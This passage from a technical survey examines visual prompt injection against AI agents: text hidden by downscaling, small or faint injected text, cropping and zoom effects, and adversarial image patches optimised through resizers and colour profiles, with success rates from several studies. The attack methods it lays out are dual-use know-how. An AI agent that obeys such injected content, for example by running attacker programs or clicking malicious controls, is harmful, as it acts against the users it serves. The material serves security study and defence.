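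| 128 × 128 | 15.3% | 30.7% | 17.7% | 7.0% | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | 5.60% |

Three of the targets come from different companies than the model that selected the training images, yet the attack worked on them almost as well as on Qwen3.5-Plus. The attack also takes little specialised effort. QR-Monster, an existing tool for blending code-like patterns into pictures, averaged 41.08% at 64 pixels without any of the extra training, while Z-image-Turbo, a general image generator, reached 13.34%. A fourth round of training made the attack less effective, and its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 38.67%.

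These percentages measure how often the models read the text, since the models had been asked to report it and "success" means that they did. They don't directly measure whether people can see the phrases. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the model under test did not report the phrases at 512 pixels, not that they are invisible to a human viewer.

### Why a better kernel doesn't remove the letters

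Anamorpher and the generator of Zhao and colleagues both produce images that read differently when downscaled, but they depend on opposite properties of the resizer. Anamorpher uses an aliasing attack, which stores its message in scattered pixels that a particular kernel weights heavily, so averaging over all the pixels dilutes the message. The generator of Zhao and colleagues uses a coarse-structure attack, in which averaging reveals the message because it is stored in the average brightness of whole regions.

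As a simplified example, suppose the letters are on average 30 levels darker than their background, while the texture randomly moves individual pixels up or down by about 60 levels. At full size, the texture is twice as strong as the letters. Shrinking the picture to an eighth of its width and height with area averaging combines 64 pixels into one. Averaging divides random variation by the square root of the number of pixels, so the texture falls from 60 levels to 7.5. The letters are still 30 levels darker than their background, which makes them four times as strong as the texture.

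More generally, if *d* is the difference in brightness, *t* the strength of the texture and *β* the factor by which each side shrinks, the letters stand out from the texture by

*β* × *d* / *t*

as long as their strokes are wider than the blocks being averaged. From 512 pixels, this gives 4 at 64 pixels, 2 at 128, and only about 0.8 at 336. Real textures are less random than this, so the formula can't predict success rates, but it helps explain why the measured ones fall so steeply.

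Nearest neighbour would be the safer kernel in this example. It keeps one pixel from each block, texture included, so the ratio stays at one half however far the picture shrinks. Although nearest neighbour is the worst kernel against an aliasing attack, it helps a coarse-structure attack the least. Anti-aliasing helps the letters emerge, even though it largely stops attacks that use hidden pixels. Zhao and colleagues used the Lanczos kernel in their main test, and in a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate was almost the same with area averaging.

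An aliasing attack needs the right kernel and output size, so Trail of Bits had to fingerprint each product. An attack with coarse letters works as long as the image is shrunk enough, but it limits the choice of cover picture because the scene has to be busy and its light and shade have to follow the text. People can also see the message in the large image by squinting, which blurs away the texture much as shrinking does.

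### From reading to acting

Zhao and colleagues then placed the 300 images on a web page and had two agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, visit it in a 1920 × 1080 browser window. Beside the image, the page had ordinary form controls, three harmless buttons and ten elements that stood in for an attacker's controls. The researchers recorded whether each agent stated the hidden phrase and whether it did something the attacker would want, such as clicking one of the ten elements.

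| Agent's model | Stated the phrase: baseline | Stated the phrase: attack | Harmful action: baseline | Harmful action: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.33% | 67.67% | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o | 12.67% | 30.33% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

Recovery of the text roughly doubled, but harmful actions stayed rare. If each rate is based on 300 episodes, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o, and increases that small could be due to chance. In one recorded case, the agent read an instruction to click a delete button and clicked the matching element. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as evidence of influence rather than reliable hijacking.

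Even the recovery figures may be inflated, because the agents were instructed to inspect the picture for "hidden textual cue[s]", identify the hidden text and use the page's controls to complete the task. An agent doing an ordinary task would not have these instructions. They may also have increased the number of harmful actions by encouraging agents to connect the phrase with the buttons.

The recovery rates are also surprisingly high for an attack that depends on shrinking. The page displayed each image at its full 512 pixels. If the agent's software sent the whole window to GPT-4o and OpenAI applied the resizing rule it uses for its older models, the image would have reached the model about 364 pixels wide. The earlier test averaged only 5.60% at 336 pixels. Most likely, the agents found much of the text at close to full size because they were searching for it. The earlier test excluded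 images that a model could read at 512 pixels, but the web-agent test did not. The web-agent test therefore shows that agents can find text in a busy image and seldom act on it, but it is weak evidence that resizing caused them to find it.

### Which products shrink images enough

Zhao and colleagues call the reduction from 512 to 64 pixels a stress test and do not claim that deployed models use it. For comparison, the table gives a rough estimate, based on the providers' published limits, of the factor by which each side shrinks for the 2560 × 1440 screenshot used earlier and for a 4000 × 4000 photograph uploaded by a user. It assumes nothing else resizes the image first.

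| Model | Setting | Screenshot | 4,000-pixel upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | default | none | 2.1 |
| Earlier Claude models | default | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | original or auto | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | high or auto | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemma, without extra windows | fixed | 2.9 across, 1.6 down | 4.5 |

For screenshots, most of these reductions are too small for either attack. An aliasing attack needs pixels that the resizer doesn't read, and below a twofold reduction only nearest neighbour skips any. For the attack that uses coarse letters, a 512-pixel-wide picture on the example screen would still be 273 pixels wide after GPT-5.1's resizing, in the range where the measured success rate was only a few percent.

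GPT-6 Astra's *low* setting is the exception, since it would reduce the same picture to about 102 pixels. Ordinary text would then be too small to read, so the setting is a poor choice for an agent that works from a screen. Such an agent needs a legible view to do its job, which protects it to some extent. That protection disappears if the developer shrinks screenshots heavily before sending them, whatever the provider's limits are.

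Aliasing attacks are harder to carry out through a screenshot than through an uploaded file. The resizer applies its sampling grid to the whole screenshot, so the pixels it reads from the attacker's picture depend on the picture's position. Scrolling the page by one pixel can misalign the pattern, and the browser may already have resized the picture to fit the layout. With an uploaded file, the attacker controls every pixel and knows where the image begins.

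Uploads are the more exposed route for that reason, and because the attacker can increase the reduction by making the picture larger. When an image is reduced 3.7-fold or 5.2-fold, plain bilinear scaling skips most of the pixels. The success of an aliasing attack still depends on the kernel, which can't be inferred from the size limits. Trail of Bits' results imply that several Gemini products combined a large enough reduction with an exploitable kernel in August 2025. Gemini's current reduction can't be inferred from Google's published token budgets.

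Coarse letters might also work in large uploads. Zhao and colleagues measured 17.68% at a fourfold reduction and 58.75% at an eightfold reduction, but they tested only 512-pixel originals. The reductions for GPT-5.1 and for GPT-6 Astra's *low* setting fall between those two. Trail of Bits expects phones and other small devices to be more exposed than the products it tested, because their software more often forces images to a fixed size and offers weaker resizing methods by default.

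## Resolution limits, cropping and zoom

The messages hidden in the last section's images became visible only when software shrank the images. An attacker can also use ordinary small print or faint text, which a person may overlook on a busy screen. Such text can influence a model only if it is still legible in the model view. That depends largely on the pixel budget, the number of pixels the developer and provider allow per image.

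### How large text has to be

If software shrinks each side of a screenshot by a factor *β*, text of font size *h* reaches the model at size *h*/*β*. (Font size covers the full height of the type, and a capital letter fills about 70% of it.) A model that needs a font size of at least *m* pixels in its own view will therefore misread or miss any text on the original screen that is smaller than

*β* × *m*

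Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured roughly where *m* lies. They wrote 1,000 harmful requests in black on white images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, using twelve font sizes, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer complied. The table gives the share of answers that complied at selected font sizes.

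| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Same request typed as text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

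Compliance climbs steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levels off. Balakrishnan and colleagues place the threshold at around 8 to 10 pixels. Above it, the rates mostly reflect how readily each model complies. GPT-4o, for example, complied with far more requests when they were typed. The requests came from the user and the model had no other task, so the experiment tested reading and refusal more than visual prompt injection.

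The threshold is close to the size of everyday interface text. Claude Code shrinks a MacBook Pro screenshot from 3456 to about 1372 pixels wide, so *β* is about 2.5. A 12-point label is 24 pixels high on a Retina display but about 9.5 pixels high when it reaches the model, and an 8-point footnote is about 6. If Claude can't read text, Anthropic advises users to enlarge it in the app, since changing the display resolution won't help.

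The resolution limit can change during a task. Once a request contains more than 20 images, Anthropic applies a stricter limit to all of them, and its guide suggests keeping each side to 2,000 pixels. A developer who shrinks 2,560-pixel screenshots to 2,000 pixels to comply makes their text 22% smaller.

### Prominence matters as well as legibility

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested injections that had to compete with a real request. In each of 100 tasks, the user asked a question about a scanned document, and the attacker added one line of text to the scan. Instead of describing a goal, the line supplied the start of the attacker's desired answer. Another model refined the wording over up to 50 rounds. An attack succeeded only if the target called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right arguments.

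By default the line ran across the top of the page in whatever size filled the width, on a black strip. The researchers then varied one setting at a time:

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| 8-pixel font | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 12-pixel font | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 16-pixel font | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| 24-pixel font | 32% | 39% | 70% |
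| Strip lightened about halfway to the page colour | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Strip almost the page colour | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Line in the centre of the page | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Line at the left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| Line at the right | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| Image halved, then enlarged again | 25% | 4% | 57% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently read the small and faint versions, because it usually made the exact tool call. Claude Opus 4.7's rate, by contrast, kept rising well past 10 pixels, where the earlier test had levelled off. The results probably differ because Balakrishnan and colleagues used images containing only the instruction, so legibility was enough. An injected line in a document that the user has asked about probably also has to stand out.

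Small type and blur affect the models differently. GPT-5.5 handled a 12-pixel font better than Claude, but it was far less likely to follow an injection after the researchers shrank the image to half size and enlarged it again. A team therefore can't use a font-size test to predict how its model will respond to a blurred image.

Chen and colleagues appear to have reused wording they had optimised for the default layout, so an attacker who optimised for 8-pixel text might do better. They also placed the image in the user's message, and they expect the attack to be weaker when the image arrives as tool output, which is how an agent normally receives screenshots.

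In tests on older models, injected text also worked much less often at small sizes. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, put instructions into photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo without a user question. Eight wordings had each succeeded at least 90% of the time in large neon-purple letters. Their average success rate fell to 38% at 0.30 of the starting font scale, 10% at 0.20 and zero at 0.10. The researchers also tried letters coloured to match the background. These succeeded 19% of the time when they were 20 levels brighter than the background, and never when they were 5 levels brighter. The most successful concealed version worked 64% of the time.

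The best position seems to depend on the model and the image. Nagaraja and colleagues favoured the top right and the bottom middle, whereas Chen and colleagues got their best results across the top. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) also found that the effect of position varied, while larger and more opaque text generally worked better.

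### Faint text in real products

Faint text can escape a person because eyesight depends on the display, the lighting and where the person happens to look. A model receives numbers, and a difference of 10 levels between letter and background is there in the data whatever the lighting. Shrinking weakens it, though. If a stroke is *w* pixels wide and differs from its background by *d* levels, averaging over blocks *β* pixels wide reduces the difference to about

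*d* × *w* / *β*

when *w* is smaller than *β*. With one-pixel strokes and a threefold reduction, black text on white keeps a difference of 85 levels, while text that began 15 levels from its background keeps only 5. Small size and low contrast therefore compound each other.

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated in October 2025 that faint text could be used to attack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. They put light blue instructions on a yellow background in a web page. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked Comet about it, the assistant followed the instructions and misused its browser tools.

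Comet is closed-source, but the researchers believe that it extracted the text from the screenshot, possibly with optical character recognition (OCR), and passed it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. If so, the model's pixel budget may not have mattered, because the model received text and only the extractor had to read the image. Fellou, another AI browser in the same post, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted input. It sent a page's content to its model when a user asked it to visit the page, so that attack needed no image. The post gives no success rates for either browser.

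In InkJect, a 2026 demonstration by the security company DeepKeep, an attacker hides instructions in a picture and puts it in a public code repository. A coding agent then opens the picture while working on a project. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use. The attack affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepKeep notified OpenAI and Anthropic.

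DeepKeep concealed the text in two ways. The first was white or nearly white lettering on a white background. In an ordinary opaque image, the lettering must have been slightly off-white, because letters exactly the same color as the background can't be read. The second was skewed or distorted lettering that the models could read but OCR-based scanners could not, so the scanners had no usable text to search for suspicious phrases.

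It is unclear how often InkJect works. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, says that all four models obeyed both versions, while Davison says that success varied between models. Neither gives a success rate. The result is also hard to reconcile with the zero success rates that Chen and colleagues measured for the faintest text on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. However, those models are newer and were given a different task, and DeepKeep may have counted a few successes among many attempts.

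Skewing text probably makes the attack less effective too. When Balakrishnan and colleagues rotated their images by 30 degrees, compliance fell from 74.5% to 37.7% for Mistral Large 3 and from 18.0% to 8.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's low rate didn't change.

### What higher resolution gains and costs

Developers have good reasons to send more pixels. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends *original* detail when text is tiny or handwritten. Sharper views also help agents click on small controls. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) reports that zooming into a region of about 1,000 pixels before clicking raised accuracy by 28.47 percentage points on *ScreenSpot-Pro*, which tests whether models can find small targets in professional software on high-resolution screens. The gain on a second benchmark was only 2.17 points.

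Higher resolution also makes an attacker's small text legible. Near the threshold of legibility, a modest increase in text size is enough. Mistral Large 3's compliance rose from 15.0% to 67.9% when the text grew from 6 pixels to 8. Enlarging a screenshot's sides by a third has the same effect on letter size, so a team that raises its resolution to fix missed clicks may also expose its agent to text that was too blurred to read at the old setting.

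Keeping the resolution low is a weak defence. An attacker can use larger letters, though people are more likely to notice them. The agent also can't read small print that it needs, including genuine warnings.

### What a crop removes

Cropping discards part of the screen so that the rest can use the whole pixel budget. A *centre crop* keeps the middle of the picture, and image classifiers often use one to get a square. The largest centred square in a 2560 × 1440 screenshot keeps 56% of it and drops 560 columns on each side. An injected line in a sidebar would disappear, but so might the left end of the address bar, where the site's name appears.

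A *viewport crop* keeps the part of a web page visible in the browser window. It leaves out everything further down the page, along with the browser's address bar and security warnings. Developers can also exclude parts of the screen on purpose. For example, Claude Code hides other apps that the user hasn't approved and keeps its own terminal window out of screenshots. Anthropic says that excluding the terminal stops its text from feeding back into the model.

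A *content-dependent crop* varies with what is on the screen. *AdaGround* (2026) describes several rules that current methods use to set the crop, such as fixed ratios, size triggers, the spread between candidate targets, and a window around the area the model attends to. Most of these rules depend on the image, so someone who controls part of a page may be able to influence where the crop falls.

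Suppose an email program shows a banner saying that a message came from outside the company, and the message has an injected line near the bottom. A crop around that line removes the banner, the sender's address and most of the message. The line now fills more of the picture, with less around it to show that a stranger wrote it. A crop around the *Reply* button could just as easily remove the injected line and make the agent safer.

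More cropping doesn't always improve accuracy. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) reports that repeated cropping lowered accuracy on *ScreenSpot-V2*, an easier benchmark, from 81.84% to 77.20% and took more than eleven times as long. UI-Zoomer's method crops only when the model seems uncertain. *MEGA-GUI* lets the system zoom back out after a wrong crop, which would also bring back a warning that the crop had cut out.

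### A second look at the screen

Computer-use tools increasingly let the model choose what to crop. In the toolset that Anthropic released in August 2026, Claude can specify a rectangle on the screen, and the developer's software captures that region at full resolution and scales it to fit the usual screenshot size. Claude uses this action when text or controls are too small to read in the first screenshot. The action is on by default but was off by default in the previous version, so a team that upgrades must turn it off if it doesn't want its agent to have the sharper view.

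Suppose a 3840 × 2160 screen shows text in a 12-pixel font, and the agent's screenshots are 1280 × 720. On a 27-inch monitor, the text is about 2 millimetres high, which a person could read but might not notice.

| Region captured | Share of the screen | Text height in the model view |
|---|---|---|
| 3840 × 2160 | 100% | 4 pixels |
| 1920 × 1080 | 25% | 8 pixels |
| 960 × 540 | 6.25% | 16 pixels |

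The text is too small to read reliably in the full screenshot. The 960-pixel crop makes it easy to read, but the agent no longer sees the other fifteen sixteenths of the screen.

Zooming in can expose an attack. An agent about to press a large *Download* button might zoom in and find the word "advertisement" beside it. Zooming also helps against the images that Zhao and colleagues made, because their coarse letters blend into the texture at full size. But it can also deliver an attack, because an injected line that was a grey smudge in the first view becomes readable after zooming. An attacker can make this more likely by placing the line next to small print that the agent must read for its task.

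Other systems give the model more freedom. In OpenAI's example code for GPT-6 Astra, the model writes Python that can take a screenshot and show the model any image. It could crop or enlarge the picture, or raise its contrast, which would also help it find faint text. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), the zoom tool for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL keeps every earlier crop available, so the model can crop any of them further.

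A crop from the original screen can contain detail that a crop from a shrunken copy has lost. *Zoom in, Click out* (2025) calculates each crop in the original image's coordinates, although mainly to stop small position errors from building up. Enlarging a shrunken copy doesn't restore lost detail, but it can still change what a model perceives. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) cites a training experiment in which crops from a 336-pixel copy recovered most of the benefit of crops from the original. If a developer limited the zoom to the shrunken screenshot, 4-pixel letters would stay largely illegible, but borderline text might still become readable.

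No published study appears to have tested attacks on agents that choose their own crops. Research on zooming measures whether the agent clicks or answers correctly, and the injection studies above gave each model a fixed image. *ViRA* (2026) cites audits which found that the crops returned to a model often mattered little, so an injected line could become legible in a crop and still have no effect on the agent's next action.

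## Adversarial image patches on an agent's screen

An adversarial patch is a set of small pixel changes that lead a particular model to produce an output the attacker chose. Unlike the hidden instructions described so far, it contains no words that a person could read by zooming in or squinting. If that model runs an agent, the output can be a command that the agent's software carries out.

The attacker usually controls one image, such as a post, a product photo or a wallpaper, but not how it is processed afterwards. The browser scales and positions the image, and the operating system may convert its colours for the monitor, before the agent's software takes a screenshot and shrinks it. A patch often changes pixels by no more than 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255, so a step that alters them by a similar amount can ruin it. Attackers therefore simulate these steps while they build the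 patch.

### Optimising through the resizer

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate a *gradient*, which gives, for every pixel, how much more likely the target output becomes if that pixel gets slightly brighter. The usual method, projected gradient descent, moves each pixel a little in the helpful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds a limit, and repeats this thousands of times. The attacker is looking for the perturbation *δ* that solves

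minimise loss( *f*( *p*, *q*(*x* + *δ*) ), *y* ) subject to |*δ*| ≤ *ε* at every pixel

Here *x* is the screenshot, *q* is the resizing, *p* is the text that accompanies the image, *f* is the model and *y* is the target output. The loss is small when the model is likely to write *y*. Outside the attacker's region, *δ* is zero.

Machine-learning software calculates gradients through *f* automatically, but *q* often runs in an ordinary image library such as Pillow or OpenCV, which doesn't provide gradients. The attacker therefore optimises with a *differentiable stand-in*, a version of the resizer written in a framework such as PyTorch that does nearly the same arithmetic and tracks gradients. The victim's agent later uses the real resizer.

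A stand-in for the resizer is easy to build because ordinary resizing can be written as the two matrix multiplications that Xiao and colleagues used, *L* · *X* · *R*, where *X* is the full-size image. If *G* is the gradient for the small image, the gradient for the full-size image is *L*ᵀ · *G* · *R*ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Each original pixel gets a share of the gradient proportional to its weight in the kernel, and a pixel that the kernel skips gets none. The stand-in therefore has to use the same kernel as the real resizer. If it averages whole blocks while the real resizer reads 4 pixels in 16, the model receives a different perturbation from the one the attacker optimised.

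A patch optimised on one screenshot may work only on that screenshot. Expectation over transformation addresses this by replacing the fixed processing with a random one:

minimise the average over *t* of loss( *f*( *p*, *t*(*x* + *δ*) ), *y* ), with the same limit on *δ*

Each *t* is one possible set of changes, such as a small shift, a different display size or other content around the image. Nobody can average over every possible set, so the attacker samples a few at random for each step. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique to a 2018 paper by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok. The technique prepares a patch only for changes like those sampled, and a wider range makes the optimisation harder because a single *δ* has to work for all of them.

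### Patches that work on one screen or on many

Aichberger and colleagues tested their 2025 attack, Malicious Image Patches, on a Windows agent that ran on the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta. The patch covered about a seventh of the screenshot, either in the middle of the desktop wallpaper or as the picture in a Bluesky post. They optimised the patch through a stand-in for the resizer until the model gave every token of the target output a probability above 99%.

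The researchers designed each patch to make the model write one of two complete programs, which the agent's software would run immediately. One program filled up the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as successful only if the model wrote the program exactly. The researchers made some patches from one user request and one screenshot, and others from all combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. The table gives the range across these two settings and the two programs, first when the model always picks its most likely next token and then when it samples at random.

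| Patch made from | Tested on | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screenshot | The same pair | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screenshot | New requests | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screenshot | New screenshots | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screenshots | The same combinations | 100% | 90–93% |
| 12 requests, 12 screenshots | New requests and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
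| 12 requests, 12 screenshots | The same, with a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

Training a patch on 12 screenshots raised its success rate on new screens from zero to nearly 100%, but took 20,000 to 28,000 optimisation steps instead of 600 to 3,000. However, the new screens differed only around the patch. On the desktop, the icons moved without covering it, and on Bluesky, the post with the patch always came first in the feed. The results therefore show that a patch can work with new surroundings, but not whether it can work in a new position.

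The screen parser draws the numbered boxes and also writes a list of buttons, which the model reads along with the image. The patches were made without the second parser's boxes or lists, but still worked part of the time. They were also somewhat less effective in the middle of a task. When the agent had first opened a browser and navigated to Bluesky on its own, their success rate on new screenshots was 42% for one program and 67% for the other, even when the model always chose the most likely token.

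Changing the model weakened the attack more. The researchers optimised one patch for three Llama 3.2 models together, which took about 74,000 steps, and it succeeded at least 92% of the time on each. It failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision without instruction training, even though the first three included the instruction-trained version of that model.

### Colours that change between page and screenshot

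The Windows experiments placed patches directly into screenshots. A real attacker has to put the patch on a page, and a screenshot does not always record the colour values that the page specifies. The computer may convert those values using the monitor's *colour profile*, a file that describes how that type of screen displays colour.

Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, modelled this conversion. If *M* is the conversion and *x* a pixel, then for a small change *δ*

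*M*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *M*(*x*) + *J* · *δ*

where *J* is a 3 × 3 matrix that mixes red, green and blue. A change that the attacker made only to the red value can arrive as a weaker change in red with a little green added, while every other colour on the page shifts too.

The conversion does not supply gradients either, so Wang and colleagues trained a separate neural network to imitate each monitor, using 16,240 pairs of images from before and after conversion. The optimisation then ran through the imitation network, a differentiable resizer and the agent's model in turn. An attacker doesn't need to own the monitors, because many profiles are public and software can apply them.

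The tests covered five open models on real and generated web pages, with changes limited to 16 levels. An attack succeeded if the agent produced the attacker's exact action, by default a click at one randomly chosen point.

| Model | Colour conversion modelled | Colour conversion ignored | Best pop-up with written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 97.5% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Phi-4 | 96.3% | 0% | 9.5% |
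| Llama 3.2 11B | 97.2% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 97.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 0% | 6.2% |

For the middle column, the researchers optimised changes on the screenshot, as Aichberger and colleagues had, and then wrote those changes into the page. A colour difference that most people would never notice made the attack fail completely. The test counts only an exact click as a success, so some of these failures may have been clicks in the wrong place. The effect also depends on how the agent captures the screen. An agent in a virtual machine with no physical monitor may apply no colour profile, or the same one for every user, in which case the attacker would avoid this problem.

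WebInject assumes more control than most attackers would have. The attacker must be able to edit the page's source code, and the perturbation can cover most of the page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of source code access may not hold for a highly trusted site such as Amazon. The main results also assume a single known monitor. Preparing for several monitors at once reduced success slightly, partly because the perturbation had to fit within the area all the screens shared.

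### Pages that rearrange themselves

Someone who uploads a product photo to an online shop can't choose where it appears on the page. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) reports two searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com that showed the same product in different positions, surrounded by different items. In tests that reproduced such changes, earlier attacks, including Malicious Image Patches, had success rates near zero.

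Their attack is called Chameleon, like the unrelated scaling attack by Zeeshan and Satti. A language model generates many versions of the target website, and the optimisation places the image at varying points in them. A second term in the loss is meant to increase the *attention* on the image, which is the weight the attacked model gives to that part of its input when it writes each token.

Han and colleagues identified another problem in their October 2026 study of an attack they call WebMirage. Many web agents number the elements on a page and have the model reply with a number. The attacker's product might be number 3 on one visit and number 7 on the next, so a patch that always produces "click 3" would often select a competitor. WebMirage recalculates the right answer for every simulated page:

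minimise the average over *k* and *z* of loss( *f*( *p*ₖ, *u*( page(*x* + *δ*, *k*, *z*) ) ), *y*ₖ )

Here *x* is the attacker's image alone, *k* is the slot where it appears, *z* is the set of neighbouring images, and *u* is the resizing, cropping and cutting into patches, rewritten in PyTorch. The numbered list in *p*ₖ and the target answer *y*ₖ change with the slot.

The researchers also analysed the agents' code to find which words of a reply determine the action, since the software discards the rest. Optimising only for those words shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

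Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks covering 13 public websites and a test shop, with six open models, including LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3 Vision and Qwen2-VL. To avoid harming anyone, they swapped the image inside their own browser and never uploaded it. They used only tasks in which the agent had picked a different item without the attack, so every success was a changed decision. The average success rate of 91.9% applies to page arrangements already used in the optimisation. The best earlier attack, Zhang and colleagues' Chameleon, averaged 17.4%, but Han and colleagues had adapted it to choose a fixed number, which disadvantages it when the numbering changes.

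WebMirage's success rate fell surprisingly little in new arrangements. On the public websites, it dropped by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for shops, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points for home services. In a harder test with four competing products, success still averaged 80.0% when both the neighbours and the position changed. However, the image moved only between slots of similar size, and the rest of the page stayed the same during optimisation.

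The size of the image mattered more. The attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when the image filled 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. A thumbnail of 300 × 300 pixels fills about 4.3% of a 1920 × 1080 screenshot and 2.4% of a 2560 × 1440 one, so a larger screen puts the attacker at a disadvantage unless the browser also enlarges the image.

WebMirage doesn't cover agents that answer with screen coordinates instead of element numbers. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, include such agents. Their attack, PRAC, has no fixed target action. It tries to maximise

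the average of log( attention on the attacker's image / attention on the whole screenshot )

across every slot in a product grid and many sets of competing products. The idea is that a model which concentrates on one product will tend to choose it. On a mock shop showing five products, agents selected the attacker's 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the unmodified image, which is what chance would give. The limit was only 8 levels per pixel, half of what WebMirage normally used, and the models included Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. The attacker did have to know the type of grid that the shop used.

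Making an agent choose the wrong product is less harmful than making it run a malicious program, but it is probably easier, because the user has already asked the agent to choose a product. For the same reason, a filter that looks for dangerous actions has little to detect.

### From the target text to actual damage

Most of these success rates cover only the model's output or a single click. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the agent's software accepted the output as an action and whether the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted. The September 2026 study used 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private key, changing a configuration file or stopping a service. Each goal was tested on two kinds of web page and alongside four harmless tasks, for a total of 120 cases per model and 600 in all.

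The patch was 700 × 500 pixels at a fixed place on the page. The researchers optimised it separately for each of the five models. They allowed changes of about 32 levels, more than the other studies did.

| Model | Produced the target text | Produced a valid action | Caused the intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
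| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the text every time but never caused the harm, so counting only text would have ranked the safest of these agents as the most vulnerable. Some models surrounded the command with explanations or broke it into fragments that the software couldn't use. Others typed into the wrong window or returned to the user's task. In some successful attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's command and then finished the user's task, which would make the attack easy to miss.

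Liu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to browser rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes, which alter the pattern before it reaches the model, but they don't measure these effects separately. They also describe the first column inconsistently, presenting all 600 cases as live runs but elsewhere calling the text rate an offline measurement. If the rate was measured offline, the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% includes the effects of rendering and capture on the patch; if it was measured live, the drop mostly reflects how the agent's software handled the text. The harm figure may also be somewhat high for agents in general, because all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal.

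A separate test moved the patch around a 3 × 3 set of positions. It produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training, but in none of the 96 trials at the other eight positions. If those trials were independent, the true success rate at those eight positions is probably below about 3%. The paper doesn't state how far the patch moved. A few pixels might have been enough to break it, since a small shift changes how the image lines up with the model's patch grid.

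WebMirage and PRAC kept working when their images moved, most likely because they were optimised for several positions, while AgentHijack was optimised for one. The failures in AgentHijack's placement test are therefore a weakness of patches trained for a single position, which an attacker can partly overcome by training for more. But WebMirage and PRAC moved the image only between a few known slots, so neither result shows that a patch would work at an arbitrary scroll position.

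### What a real attacker would know

The experiments differ in what the attacker controls and in which uncertainties the optimisation took into account.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Varied during optimisation | Kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Image Patches | One image | Requests, surroundings, in one case models | Position |
| WebInject | The page's source code | Requests, past actions, in some tests monitors | The page |
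| WebMirage | One image | Slot, neighbours, requests, past actions | Image size, rest of the page |
| PRAC | One product image | Slot, neighbours | Type of product grid |
| AgentHijack | One image | Requests, screenshots | Position, page template |

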